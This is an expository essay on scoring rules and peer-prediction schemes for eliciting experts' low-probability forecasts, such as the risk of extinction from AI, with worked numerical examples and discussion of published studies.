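The Brier reward hardly distinguishes one small probability from another, even when none of the obstacles so far applies. Suppose an organiser asks whether a particular volcano will erupt within a year. Everyone will see the answer, the experts will be alive to collect their money, and the money will keep its value. A volcanologist who puts the chance at 1% still gains very little by reporting 1% rather than another small number.

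### What a wrong small number costs

Under a quadratic scoring rule, the expected loss from misreporting is proportional to the squared gap between report and belief. With $1,000 at stake, a forecaster who believes 60% and reports 50% loses $10 on average. A volcanologist with the same stake who believes 1% and reports 0.1% loses only 8 cents on average, although she has understated the danger tenfold. She would still earn the most on average by reporting her true belief, but few people would rethink an answer for 8 cents.

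Experts would not do much research for this reward either. Suppose the volcanologist would say 1% off the top of her head, and a month of study would move her to 0.1% or 1.9% with equal chances. The month's work would raise her expected reward by the same 8 cents.

The logarithmic score does better because its expected loss depends largely on the ratio between belief and report. An expert who believes 1% but reports 0.1% loses about 0.014 natural-log units in expectation, compared with 0.020 for one who believes 60% but reports 50%. The table gives both rules in dollars, with the logarithmic score scaled so that reporting 50% instead of 60% has an expected cost of $10 under either rule.

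| Belief | Report | Expected loss, Brier reward | Expected loss, logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | $10 | $10 |
| 1% | 10% | $8.10 | $35 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 8 cents | $7 |
| 0.01% | 0.001% | under a thousandth of a cent | 7 cents |

The organiser would have to raise the stake from $1,000 to about $86,000 for the volcanologist's understatement to cost her $7 under the Brier reward. Under both rules, exaggerating tenfold costs her more than understating tenfold, and under the Brier reward it costs 100 times as much. Both rules are therefore least useful to an organiser whose main worry is that experts will play down a danger.

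The logarithmic score can leave forecasters with large debts. On the table's scale, a forecaster who reported 0.1% owes about $3,400 if the volcano erupts, and one who reported one in a million owes about $6,900. Each further factor of ten adds more than $1,100. A report of zero creates an infinite debt, which no one can collect, so a real contract needs a lowest permitted report. If the organiser sets that floor at 0.1%, he can pay each expert about $3,400 in advance and never ask for more than that back. But he spends nearly that sum on every expert for every question, and he cannot tell someone who believes 1 in 1,000 from someone who believes 1 in 15 million. Even without a floor, the incentive shrinks in proportion to the probability, as the last row shows.

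Presenting the scores differently does not help with incentives. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which ran the tournament on existential risk, says in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that the Brier score is hard to read because its units are squared probabilities. It now publishes a "Brier Index", which subtracts the square root of a forecaster's Brier score from 1. (The Brier score here is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better.) On a single question that did not come true, a report of 3% would get an index of 97% and a report of 0.38% would get 99.6%, which makes the difference easier to see. But an organiser should not pay experts by their index on each question, because for a single question the index equals the improper linear rule, which encourages them to report zero for unlikely events.

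### How little one outcome reveals

An organiser also wants to know whose small numbers to trust, but survival to 2100 would barely help settle that. It would favour the superforecasters' 0.38% over the AI experts' 3% by a factor of about 1.03, so someone who started with equal confidence in the two groups would end up 50.7% confident in the superforecasters.

With volcanoes, the organiser could ask more questions. Suppose two volcanologists disagreed by the same margin, 3% against 0.38%, about each of many volcanoes whose eruptions were unrelated. If 87 of the volcanoes stayed quiet and none erupted, the record would favour the lower forecaster by ten to one. A single eruption would favour the higher forecaster by about eight to one, cancelling the evidence from nearly 80 quiet volcanoes. An eruption is therefore by far the more informative outcome, but nobody could compare forecasters after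 an extinction.

### Percentages and odds

A scoring rule pays an expert for reporting the probability she holds, so it works only if she holds one. FRI's survey of the general public suggests that many people do not. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents answered with a percentage and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X", which is lower by a factor of 750,000. The example probabilities that respondents saw may account for part of the drop, but the two medians can't both describe what the public believes.

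Paying for accuracy would have done little to close this gap. With $1,000 at stake under the Brier reward, a person who believes the probability is 5% but answers 1 in 15 million earns on average only $2.50 less than by answering truthfully, and the loss is the same for a person who believes 1 in 15 million but answers 5%.

The effect on experts may be smaller. In the discussion under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an FRI employee argued that superforecasters are more fluent in probability than the public and should be less easily misled. A reader agreed but replied that, with a gap of six orders of magnitude, even a smaller effect could be enormous. He gave the example of a switch to odds that lowered the superforecasters' estimates by only three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four. Applied to the estimates for AI, his hypothetical figures would put the superforecasters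 at about 1 in 260,000 and the experts at about 1 in 330,000, almost eliminating the much-discussed disagreement between the groups.

No one in the discussion had evidence on how large the effect on experts is. Ezra Karger of FRI said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the tournament's numbers might be too high or too low. FRI included better methods for low probabilities among the five research topics it set itself in the post *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*.

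*Improving Low-Probability Judgments* (2025), by Lehmann, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, found that people judged low-probability events more accurately when paid according to a Brier score than when simply asked. Proxy scoring, which replaces the true outcome with a combination of other people's reports, improved accuracy about as much.

This is encouraging for extinction forecasts, since proxy scoring doesn't need an outcome. It is also a little surprising, because the Brier reward gives so weak an incentive at small probabilities. Unless the stakes were very large, the participants probably weren't responding to the expected loss from each misreport. They may have taken more care because they knew someone would score them. Lehmann raises the possibility that being held to account might change people's answers under any payment formula. If so, the organiser still gets more accurate estimates,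 but the fact that honest reports maximise expected payment has little to do with it.

### Errors that push small numbers up

Explaining a scoring rule more fully can also make reports less truthful. *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020) tested one of the remedies for risk aversion, payment in chances to win a prize. Participants received an objective probability, so the experimenters knew what an honest report would be. When the experimenters explained exactly how the incentives worked, more than 40% of the reports were false, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. The false reports erred towards the middle of the scale.

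Loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain, can have a similar effect. *Lossed in translation* (Offerman and Palley, 2016) shows that under a Brier-type reward, loss aversion draws reports of beliefs near 0 or 1 towards one half. A report of 50% guarantees $750 of a $1,000 Brier reward. Suppose the volcanologist judges her reward against that $750 and minds each dollar below it twice as much as she values each dollar above it. She falls below $750 only if the volcano erupts, so a dollar counts twice as much to her in that case, and she does best to report about 2% when she believes 1%.

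A shift of one percentage point would be trivial for a forecast of rain, but here it doubles the estimate. Carelessness also pushes estimates mostly upward. An expert who believes the risk is 0.38% can understate it by at most 0.38 percentage points but can overstate it by more than 99. If one respondent in twenty enters 50% because she has no idea, the average rises by about two and a half points. This is a reason to prefer medians for small probabilities. But a median doesn't help when a question's wording shifts most people's answers in the same direction, as seems to have happened in FRI's survey.

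### Prizes for the best forecaster

Outside laboratories, organisers usually rank forecasters and reward those at the top instead of paying everyone according to a score. In the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, the top 2% earned the title of superforecaster and a paid trip to a conference. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) explains why this gives people a reason to misreport even if the underlying score is proper. A forecaster competing for a prize cares only about beating the others, and so may gain by reporting a more extreme probability than they believe, since it will outscore a more cautious forecast if it proves right.

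In their example, one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and another believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins the prize only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports more than 90%, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

With small probabilities, the same reasoning leads forecasters to undercut each other towards zero. A forecaster who believes 3% and faces an honest rival at 1% can expect to win 3% of the time by telling the truth and 97% of the time by reporting 0.5%. In a large contest, she might do better to report a high number. If a hundred rivals have all reported zero and she does the same, she shares the prize or draws lots for it, with a chance of just under 1%. If she reports the highest number in the contest, she wins alone whenever the event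 happens, which she thinks has a 3% chance. The organiser might then see many zeros and a few very high estimates from people who privately agree with each other.

In 2007, Lichtendahl and Winkler modelled two forecasters who care partly about their score and partly about coming first. As Witkowski and colleagues summarise the result, competitors who want to beat each other typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 competition on the data-science site Kaggle to predict college basketball results, told the site that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

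Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can avoid this problem if the reports and outcomes alone determine who wins the single prize. Such a contest has finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can choose among infinitely many reports. Some changes to her report therefore don't affect whether she wins, so she can't always strictly prefer an honest report.

One proposed remedy is a lottery in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of winning the prize. With two forecasters, each one's chance is one half plus half the difference between her Brier reward and her rival's. Each then maximizes her chance by reporting honestly, whatever she thinks of her rival and whatever her attitude to risk. For a long series of unrelated events, the proposal is to hold a separate lottery for each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events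 grows, the most accurate forecaster's chance of taking the prize approaches 100%.

For a single improbable event, however, the lottery is close to a coin toss. If one forecaster says 3%, the other says 0.38% and the event does not happen, their chances of winning are 49.96% and 50.04%. A forecaster who believes 1% and reports 0.1% lowers her chance of winning by only about 0.004 percentage points, so the lottery gives her almost no reason to be careful, even though it removes her reason to exaggerate.

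### The dispute over tail events

Even a good estimate of a small probability may be the wrong thing to ask for when the quantity at stake is fat-tailed. A quantity is fat-tailed if a few extreme cases can account for most of the total, as a few great plagues do for deaths from disease. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) make this case about pandemics in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*. They call the use of superforecasting tournaments to assess such risks a masquerade, and say that it violates elementary probability theory.

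The argument is clearer in a later reply by Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), *The Probability Conflation*. Let X be the number of deaths, K a threshold such as one million, and P_K the probability that X exceeds K. A tournament asks for P_K. Someone preparing for disaster needs G_K, the expected number of deaths when only outcomes above the threshold count. For any quantity with a finite average,

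G_K = K · P_K + ∫ P_x dx, with x running from K to infinity

Let P_K be the probability that a disaster kills more than K people, and G_K the expected deaths from disasters above that threshold. The product K · P_K counts only K deaths for each such disaster, so G_K adds an integral for the deaths beyond K. In the standard fat-tailed case, P_K falls in proportion to K raised to the power −α, where a smaller α means a fatter tail. G_K then equals K · P_K multiplied by α/(α − 1). That multiplier is 1.5 when α is 3, and 11 when α is 1.1. When α is 1 or less, G_K is infinite, and Taleb and colleagues put both pandemics and wars in this range. Two forecasters could therefore agree on P_K and be arbitrarily far apart on expected deaths. P_K can even fall while G_K rises, if large pandemics become rarer but worse.

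This objection is much weaker for extinction than for pandemics in general, because deaths cannot exceed the number of people alive. The expected deaths from extinction are its probability times the population. For a catastrophe defined as killing more than 10% of humanity, the expected deaths can be at most ten times the figure obtained by assuming that exactly 10% die. An error of that size would still matter to a planner.

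In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers answer that their tournaments never aimed to measure tail risks. The American intelligence community wanted better answers to questions that would soon resolve, and question writers chose events they thought had between a 10% and a 90% chance of happening. On more than 400 such questions over four years, the programme's Brier scores, where lower is better, were 25% to 70% lower than those of the official control group, rival research teams and a prediction market of analysts with access to classified information.

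Tetlock and colleagues also argue that the two programmes complement each other. In their illustration, superforecasters who catch half of all real threats raise false alarms in 16% of the cases with no threat, while ordinary forecasters who catch as many raise them in 31%. Policy-makers can decide how many false alarms they will tolerate, and at any given rate better forecasters will catch more of the real threats. They add that precaution depends on unstated probabilities. Anyone can invent a story in which genetically modified crops or a particle collider ends the world, and a government that refuses to judge how likely the stories are has no way of choosing between them.

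They expect the benefit of superforecasting methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, and concede that neither side knows how quickly. No one had yet tested whether those methods produce teams that can handle tail risks. They agree that tail risks call for other measures, including whole distributions of outcomes and the logarithmic score. Karger, Tetlock and colleagues likewise begin *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* by admitting that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions in the middle of the probability scale, so that reputation lends only modest support to an estimate of 0.38%.

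In their 2023 reply, Taleb and colleagues ask for proof that refining the estimated probability of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any practical decision. They would rather study the shape of the whole distribution, particularly its tail. This is reasonable advice for wars and pandemics, where historians have recorded enough disasters for statisticians to estimate α. It is much less useful for AI, which has no series of past catastrophes to fit a tail to. Tetlock and colleagues' point about unstated probabilities is therefore strongest for AI, where a government that wants to take precautions in proportion to the danger has to rely on someone's judgement of how likely disaster is.

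## How can experts be paid by comparing their answers with one another?

Peer prediction schemes pay an expert according to how her report relates to other experts' reports, without using the true outcome. A government that has to rely on experts' judgement of the danger from AI can therefore collect their estimates this week and pay for them next week.

These schemes pay experts promptly, while the money still has value, and they need neither a surviving observer nor a judge. An expert's answer no longer depends on what a dollar would be worth after a catastrophe, or on her impatience, which changes the value of every possible reward in the same proportion. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser 2004; published in *Management Science* in 2005) is more about product reviewers than forecasters, but it mentions outcomes too distant to motivate anyone today as one reason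 to compare people's reports with each other.

The cost is that an expert's best answer now depends on what she expects other people to say.

### An example with a 5% risk

Suppose that every expert starts with the same 5% probability of extinction by 2100 (a common prior). Each then studies her own evidence and receives a private signal, which is either alarming or reassuring and is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that the signals are conditionally independent, meaning that once the true outcome is fixed, knowing one expert's signal does not help predict another's. The example is invented, and the calculations that use it have no published source.

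Imagine 1,000 worlds that look alike to the experts at the start. Humanity dies out in 50 of them, and an expert gets an alarming signal in 40 of those. Humanity survives in the other 950, and she gets a false alarm in 190 of those. Humanity therefore dies out in 40 of the 230 worlds where she gets an alarming signal, so if she gets one, she should put the probability of extinction at 17.4%. It dies out in 10 of the 770 worlds where she gets a reassuring signal, so if she gets one of those, she should put the probability at 1.3%.

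She can also work out what another expert, her peer, has probably seen. The chance that the peer has an alarming signal is

after an alarming signal: 0.174 × 0.8 + 0.826 × 0.2 = 30.4%

after a reassuring signal: 0.013 × 0.8 + 0.987 × 0.2 = 20.8%

Even an alarmed expert thinks her peer is probably reassured, because extinction is unlikely and most alarms are false.

### Paying for matching answers

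The simplest scheme, output agreement, pays two people for giving the same answer. In 2004, Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used it in the ESP game, where two online players see the same image, type words that describe it and score points when they both type the same word. Players have labelled more than a hundred million images this way. *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) defines the scheme more generally. The organiser asks two people the same question separately, chooses a measure of the distance between their answers, and pays both more when that distance is smaller.

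A player rewarded for matching her partner's answer may type "bird" even when she recognises a woodcock, because her partner may not know the species. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) gives a case in which the shared answer is also wrong. Most people guess that Florida is the American state closest to Africa. The right answer is Maine, but an expert paid for matching other people's answers does better to say Florida.

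For a question with two possible answers, *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) gives the condition for output agreement to reward honesty: whichever signal a person receives must also be the one her peer most probably received. The alarmed expert doesn't meet this condition. If the organiser asks two experts whether their evidence is alarming and pays each $100 if their answers match, the alarmed expert expects $30.40 for answering truthfully and $69.60 for lying. The reassured expert expects $79.20 for answering truthfully. The organiser will therefore hear "reassuring" from everyone, whatever evidence they have seen.

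Waggoner and Chen prove that output agreement can reliably obtain common knowledge, meaning facts that both people know, that both know the other knows, and so on without end. For experts on extinction, the results of a famous survey might qualify, but one expert's unpublished experiment would not. Waggoner and Chen also prove that no scheme can guarantee more than common knowledge without checking the truth, unless it relies on an assumption about how people's information is related. For schemes meant to obtain more, whether such an assumption holds for extinction matters more than how clever the payment formula is.

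### The pull towards the prior

Experts on extinction usually report numbers, so the organiser can pay for closeness rather than an exact match. One way is to replace the outcome in the Brier reward with the peer's forecast, y. An expert who reports q then receives 1 − (y − q)². Her expected reward is

1 − Var(y) − (q − E[y])²

where E[y] is the forecast she expects from her peer, on average, and Var(y) measures how unsure she is about it. As in ordinary Brier scoring, only the last term contains her report, but she now does best to report E[y] instead of her own belief.

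Suppose that the peer will honestly report 17.4% or 1.3%, and that the two experts submit their forecasts at the same time. The best reports are then

after an alarming signal: 0.304 × 17.4% + 0.696 × 1.3% = 6.2%

after a reassuring signal: 0.208 × 17.4% + 0.792 × 1.3% = 4.6%

An expert who believes the probability is 17.4% reports 6.2%, and one who believes it is 1.3% reports 4.6%. Both reports are close to the 5% everyone started from.

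This happens because the peer has not seen the expert's evidence. The alarming signal raises the expert's belief by 12.4 points, but it affects the forecast she expects from her peer only by raising the chance that the peer is alarmed too, from 23% to 30.4%. Her best report therefore moves 1.2 points from the prior, about a tenth as far as her belief did. The same fraction applies after a reassuring signal.

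The pull toward the prior is strong here partly because extinction is improbable. If the prior were 50%, a signal of the same reliability would move the best report 36% as far as it moved the expert's belief. Better evidence also weakens the pull but doesn't remove it. With a 5% prior and signals that are right 95% of the time, an alarmed expert would believe the probability was 50% but report 25%.

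Experts lose little money by answering honestly under this scheme. On a $1,000 stake, an alarmed expert who reports 17.4% loses about $12.50 on average compared with reporting 6.2%, and a reassured expert who reports 1.3% loses about $1.10. Many would accept such losses, but the payment still discourages the honesty that the organiser introduced it to encourage.

The figures of 6.2% and 4.6% also assume that the peer ignores her own incentives. If she too reports 6.2% or 4.6%, the expert's best reports become 5.1% and just under 5%. After another round of such reasoning, both are 5.0% to one decimal place. Waggoner and Chen prove that when the organiser asks for the mean of some quantity, this reasoning always ends at the answer based on common knowledge, which in this example consists only of the prior. Their result applies here because a probability is the mean of a quantity that equals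 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Waggoner and Chen add that for other kinds of question the reasoning can end at a worse answer. For example, players asked which of two outcomes is likelier may settle on one that both consider almost certainly wrong.

### Scoring against the crowd's average

A single peer may be badly informed, so the organiser might prefer to compare each expert with many others. In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) introduced proxy scoring, which can use the average of other people's forecasts in place of the outcome. They wanted to score forecasters without waiting for the questions to resolve, partly so that anyone averaging the forecasts could give the better forecasters more weight.

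Each expert reports her probability, and the organiser pays her the Brier reward, using the average of everyone else's reports as y. The formula for her expected reward is unchanged, so honesty maximises it only if she expects the average to equal her own belief. She may still be very unsure how far above or below her belief the average will fall.

Lehmann explains the appeal of this scheme by the wisdom of crowds, arguing that if respondents think the average is a better estimate than their own belief, they earn the most by answering honestly, provided that the others do too. The extinction example shows that this condition isn't quite enough. The average of a large, honest crowd is more accurate there than one expert's forecast, with an expected squared error of 0.039 against 0.043, but the alarmed expert still does best to report 6.2%. She expects 6.2% from each honest peer, so she also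 expects 6.2% from the average of ten or ten thousand of them. Averaging reduces the effect of drawing an unusual peer, but it doesn't weaken her incentive to move her report towards the prior.

Lehmann notes that Witkowski and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme doesn't fully guarantee honesty. It suits questions on which an expert has no idea whether other estimates will be higher or lower than hers. An expert who knows her evidence is unusual, perhaps because she ran a disturbing experiment that hasn't been published, can predict whether the average will be higher or lower than what she believes. A reference answer that combined everyone's evidence, instead of averaging their opinions, could reduce this problem.

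### Predicting another group's median

In 2021 Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into two groups that work independently, and asks each forecaster to predict the median of the other group's forecasts. The organiser pays a forecaster more when the squared distance between the prediction and that median is smaller. Lehmann describes the method as output agreement in groups.

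The argument for comparing experts' answers with one another is that people who must guess what careful strangers will say can do no better than to look for the true answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the accurate answer a Schelling point, one that people can settle on without communicating because it stands out. The post adds that the argument depends on who takes part, because in a tournament full of poor forecasters, the good ones would predict the poor forecasts and everyone would converge on those.

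Karger and colleagues illustrate the problem with three forecasters who are asked about pandemic deaths over the next century and win a prize only if all three agree. They could all answer zero without thinking, all answer 100 million after a quick search, or all answer 500 million after serious modelling, and in each case nobody would gain by changing her answer alone. The first case is an uninformative equilibrium, which is a risk in every scheme that pays experts by comparing their answers. Karger and colleagues propose including one forecaster, Anna, who always does the serious modelling, and making sure the others know that someone like her is taking part. The others must then do the same work to match her. This assumes that serious work leads everyone to the same number, which is doubtful for extinction, since specialists who have studied the subject for years still disagree.

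A median can also distort reports in a way that an average doesn't. Suppose that in the 5% example the other group is large and honest. If humanity is going to die out, 80% of the group's members are alarmed and its median is 17.4%. If humanity is going to survive, 80% are reassured and the median is 1.3%. The alarmed expert gives the first case a probability of 17.4%, so her best prediction is

0.174 × 17.4% + 0.826 × 1.3% = 4.1%

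An alarmed expert believes the risk is 17.4%, but she reports less than the 5% she believed before seeing any evidence. A reassured expert reports 1.5%. The median doesn't reflect the minority of experts who are alarmed even when humanity survives, so the most likely median is far below the 5% prior. If both groups reason this way, round after round, all their reports end up at about 1.5%.

Karger and colleagues reach a more favourable result with a formal model, in which each forecaster receives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the true number θ. She loses α(f − θ)² if her forecast f misses the truth, because she cares about being right, and π(f − f̄)² if it misses the others' average, f̄, because the organiser pays for closeness. Her best forecast is a weighted average of the two targets:

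f = (α · E[θ] + π · E[f̄]) / (α + π)

In the model, the expert's targets for truth and for payment both equal her own noisy estimate, so she reports it. But the model assumes that before seeing any evidence, forecasters consider every possible value of θ equally likely, so there is no prior for a forecast to move towards. With the 5% prior of the extinction example and one honest peer, the target for truth is 17.4% and the target for payment is 6.2%. An expert who cares equally about truth and payment would report 11.8%. A larger prize makes her work harder, which is its purpose in the model, but it also moves her report closer to the prior.

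Karger and colleagues recognise the problem of private information. In their example, a forecaster has read a relevant article in a language that few others know, and she would do best to ignore it if she thinks the other group has missed it. They recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

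This remedy works better for evidence in obscure articles than for secret evidence. Some of the most important evidence about AI may be test results that a company hasn't published. If each member of the other team has a 0.1% chance of learning of them, there is a 95% chance that nobody on the team will. Whoever finds the evidence must also persuade enough teammates to change the median.

Forecasters may also expect the other group to be biased. Someone who thinks the other group is too optimistic about pandemics would lower her forecast to match theirs. Karger and colleagues answer that doing this no longer earns her more when everyone knows the others have excellent records. On extinction, though, an AI expert who puts the risk at 3% may be confident that a group of superforecasters will say close to 0.4%, however good their records are.

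### Paying for a prediction of the peer's evidence

All these distortions arise because the organiser compares an expert's answer with forecasts. Miller and colleagues instead compare it with another person's evidence. Their scheme assumes that the organiser knows the experts' common prior and how reliable their evidence is. Each expert reports only whether her evidence was alarming or reassuring. From her answer, the organiser calculates the probability that a particular peer will answer "alarming". After reading the peer's answer, he scores that probability with a proper scoring rule and pays the expert according to the score.

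In the 5% example, the organiser predicts a 30.4% chance that the expert's peer will report "alarming" if she reports "alarming" herself, and a 20.8% chance if she reports "reassuring". If she expects her peer to be honest, these are exactly the probabilities she holds after each signal. The scoring rule pays her most, on average, when the organiser uses her true belief about her peer, so she reports her true signal. Under the Brier reward, a false report would cost her, on average, about $9.30 of a $1,000 stake. Honest reporting is therefore a truthful equilibrium, meaning that each expert earns most on average by being honest if all the others are honest.

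Miller and colleagues use the example of a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good product satisfies 85% of its buyers and a bad one 45%. A dissatisfied buyer calculates that the next buyer still has a 54% chance of being satisfied, so if the organiser paid for matching answers, she would falsely claim to be satisfied. Suppose the organiser instead uses her answer to predict the next buyer's, and pays her according to the logarithmic score of that prediction. Her expected score is then −0.69 if she tells the truth and −0.75 if she lies. She doesn't need to do the calculation herself, as long as she trusts the organiser to do it correctly.

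Experts on extinction could also state their predictions themselves. Let r be the probability that an expert gives to her peer's signal being alarming. If she believes that the risk of extinction is p,

r = 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

so the organiser can recover her belief:

p = (r − 0.2) / 0.6

A prediction of 30.4% corresponds to a belief of 17.4%, and a prediction of 20.8% corresponds to a belief of 1.3%. He can also tell from either figure which signal she received.

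If he pays for closeness to a peer's forecast, the same method correctly converts a report of 6.2% back into 17.4% only if the peer reported her forecast honestly. But she has the same reason to distort her answer as the expert does. If he pays instead for a prediction of the peer's signal, the peer has a reason to report that signal honestly.

The scheme's weakness is that the organiser has to know the prior and the reliability of the experts' signals. Miller and colleagues suggest that a website can estimate both from its past ratings, but no such history exists for extinction. Small errors can also greatly distort the results. If false alarms occur 20% of the time but the organiser thinks it is 19%, he will interpret a prediction of 20.8% as a belief of 2.9% instead of 1.3%.

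Experts must also share the organiser's prior. Suppose he assumes 5% and pays by the Brier reward. An expert whose own prior is below about 2.5% will report "reassuring" even after an alarming signal, because her prediction for the peer is then closer to 20.8% than to 30.4%. An expert whose prior is above about 29% will report "alarming" even after a reassuring signal. Experts' final estimates of extinction risk differ so widely that their priors could easily lie outside those limits. Miller and colleagues recommend asking people for their priors as well, preferably before they see the product. An organiser can ask film critics before they see a film, but specialists on AI risk saw much of the evidence years ago and may no longer know what they would have thought without it.

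The payments may also be too small to motivate any work. An expert who does no research maximises her expected reward by answering "reassuring", and getting an 80% reliable signal first would raise that reward by only $2.14 on a $1,000 stake. Miller and colleagues prove that the organiser can cover any fixed cost of gathering evidence by scaling up all the payments, and that he can deduct a fixed sum to control the average cost. But to make a month's work worth $10,000 to the expert, he would need a stake of about $4.7 million, and one peer's answer could change her reward by as much as $2.7 million.

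A larger stake can also outweigh an expert's wish to influence policy. If she would pay $10,000 to see an alarming answer on the record, the organiser needs a stake of about $1.1 million to make a false alarm unprofitable.

### The Bayesian Truth Serum

The organiser can do without knowing the prior if he asks the experts to predict each other's answers. In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed such a scheme, the Bayesian Truth Serum. As Lehmann describes it, each respondent answers a question and then predicts how the other respondents' answers will be distributed. In its standard form, her score is

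ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α · Σⱼ x̄ⱼ · ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

Here k is the answer she gave, x̄ₖ is the share of respondents who gave that answer, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of the shares that respondents predicted for it. The share she predicted for each answer j is yⱼ, and α is a positive weight that the organiser chooses.

The first part of the formula pays for her answer. It is positive when the answer is "surprisingly common", meaning more common than the respondents predicted, and negative when the answer is less common than they predicted. The second part pays for her prediction. It is a logarithmic score that reaches its maximum, zero, when her predicted shares match the actual ones.

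The scheme rewards surprisingly common answers because experts with different evidence make different predictions about their colleagues' answers. In the extinction example, an alarmed expert expects 30.4% of her colleagues to be alarmed, while a reassured expert expects 20.8%. The collective prediction lies between these figures. The alarmed expert therefore expects "alarming" to be more common than the crowd predicts, although she knows it will probably be a minority answer. The reassured expert likewise expects the crowd to underestimate "reassuring", so each expects her own true answer to earn the bonus.

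The table gives the results for a large crowd of honest experts.

| | Humanity will die out | Humanity will survive |
|---|---|---|
| Share who answer "alarming" | 80% | 20% |
| Share the crowd predicts for "alarming" | 28.2% | 22.4% |
| Score for answering "alarming" | +1.04 | −0.11 |
| Score for answering "reassuring" | −1.27 | +0.04 |

The organiser calculates the score from the experts' answers, so he can pay them without waiting for the outcome. An alarmed expert, who gives the first column a probability of 17.4%, expects a score of 0.09 if she tells the truth and −0.19 if she lies. A reassured expert expects 0.02 if she tells the truth and −0.10 if she lies. Both therefore have a reason to tell the truth, whereas output agreement would have led the alarmed expert to hide her evidence.

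The scheme still assumes that the experts have a common prior, even though the organiser needn't know it. *Collective Revelation* illustrates the assumption with a question about taste in wine. Each person's preference for red or white must behave like the result of an independent, private random event, and all the respondents must know how likely each result is. Lehmann says that an organiser could use the two answers to check whether respondents share a prior, but that no study has reported doing so. He adds that published data from similar exercises often show very different priors.

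It is even harder to accept that experts' signals are independent when the question is extinction. If a thousand experts had independent signals that were each 80% reliable, about 800 would be alarmed if humanity was going to die out and about 200 if it wasn't, so the organiser could learn which was true by counting the alarmed experts. Real experts read the same papers and can all make the same mistake, so most of a large panel might be alarmed, or most might be reassured, regardless of what is going to happen.

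The original scheme also needs a large crowd. Lehmann notes that to test a prediction that one respondent in sixteen will give some answer, the organiser needs at least sixteen respondents. Miller and colleagues' scheme works with three, and later versions of the Truth Serum work with two or three. Choice-matching, a related scheme, scores a respondent partly on the predictions made by others who chose the same answer. Karger and colleagues note that it too relies on a common prior, in this case about how many respondents of each type there are.

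### When the answer is a probability

Lehmann points out that the Truth Serum works only for questions with categorical answers, such as "yes" and "no" or "alarming" and "reassuring". Its formula compares the share of people who gave an answer with the share that people predicted would give it. If experts can report any number between 0 and 100%, few if any will write exactly 17.4%, for example, and nobody can sensibly predict how many will.

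The organiser could turn probabilities into categories by asking experts to choose among ranges. Miller and colleagues prove that a version of their scheme can work this way when the world has only two possible states, such as a product being good or bad, and higher signals are always stronger evidence for the same one. The organiser divides the scale of beliefs into equal ranges, treats each expert as if her belief were the midpoint of the range she chose, and pays her by a quadratic rule. Honest experts then choose the range that contains their belief.

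Equal ranges suit product reviews better than estimates of extinction risk. With ten equal ranges, everyone who puts the risk below 10% gives the same answer. The organiser would need at least 34 to separate an estimate of 0.4% from one of 3%, and most of those ranges would lie in a part of the scale that few experts use. Miller and colleagues say that other divisions may work, but their proof covers only equal ranges.

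A probability also mixes an expert's evidence with her prior. In the example, an expert with a 5% prior reaches 1.3% after a reassuring signal, and one with a 0.33% prior reaches the same 1.3% after an alarming signal. Both make the same prediction about a peer, so a scheme that pays for such predictions treats them alike, and the organiser can't tell from their forecasts alone that one has seen an alarming signal. He can tell them apart if he asks for signals instead, but then he must persuade each expert to reduce everything she knows about extinction to a category, and he must choose the prior to combine with it himself.

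## Can a better-informed forecaster stand in for the truth?

When an organiser pays experts according to how close their forecasts are to a peer's, an alarmed expert who puts the risk of extinction at 17.4% can expect to earn the most by reporting 6.2%, because the peer hasn't seen her evidence. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose comparing her forecast with that of someone who has seen it and many others. They say this could work for questions such as economic and political outcomes in the distant future. The calculations below that apply the scheme to extinction have no published source.

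### How the market runs

Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds what she knows privately and reports a probability. After every report, the organiser ends the market with a small fixed probability α. Whoever reported last supplies the reference answer, r. The last k forecasters receive a flat fee, and everyone before them receives

r · ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) · ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))

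where q is the forecaster's own report and q₀ is the report just before hers. If r were 1 or 0, this would be the logarithmic score for a known outcome, minus the score her predecessor would have earned. For any r in between, it averages those two payments, with r as the weight. Srinivasan and colleagues call the underlying score the negative cross-entropy between her forecast and the last one.

Suppose the market stands at 5%, a forecaster moves it to 17.4%, and the organiser pays $1,000 per unit of score. She gains $276 if the last forecast is 30% and loses $112 if it is 2%. Her expected payment is highest when she reports what she expects the last forecast to be.

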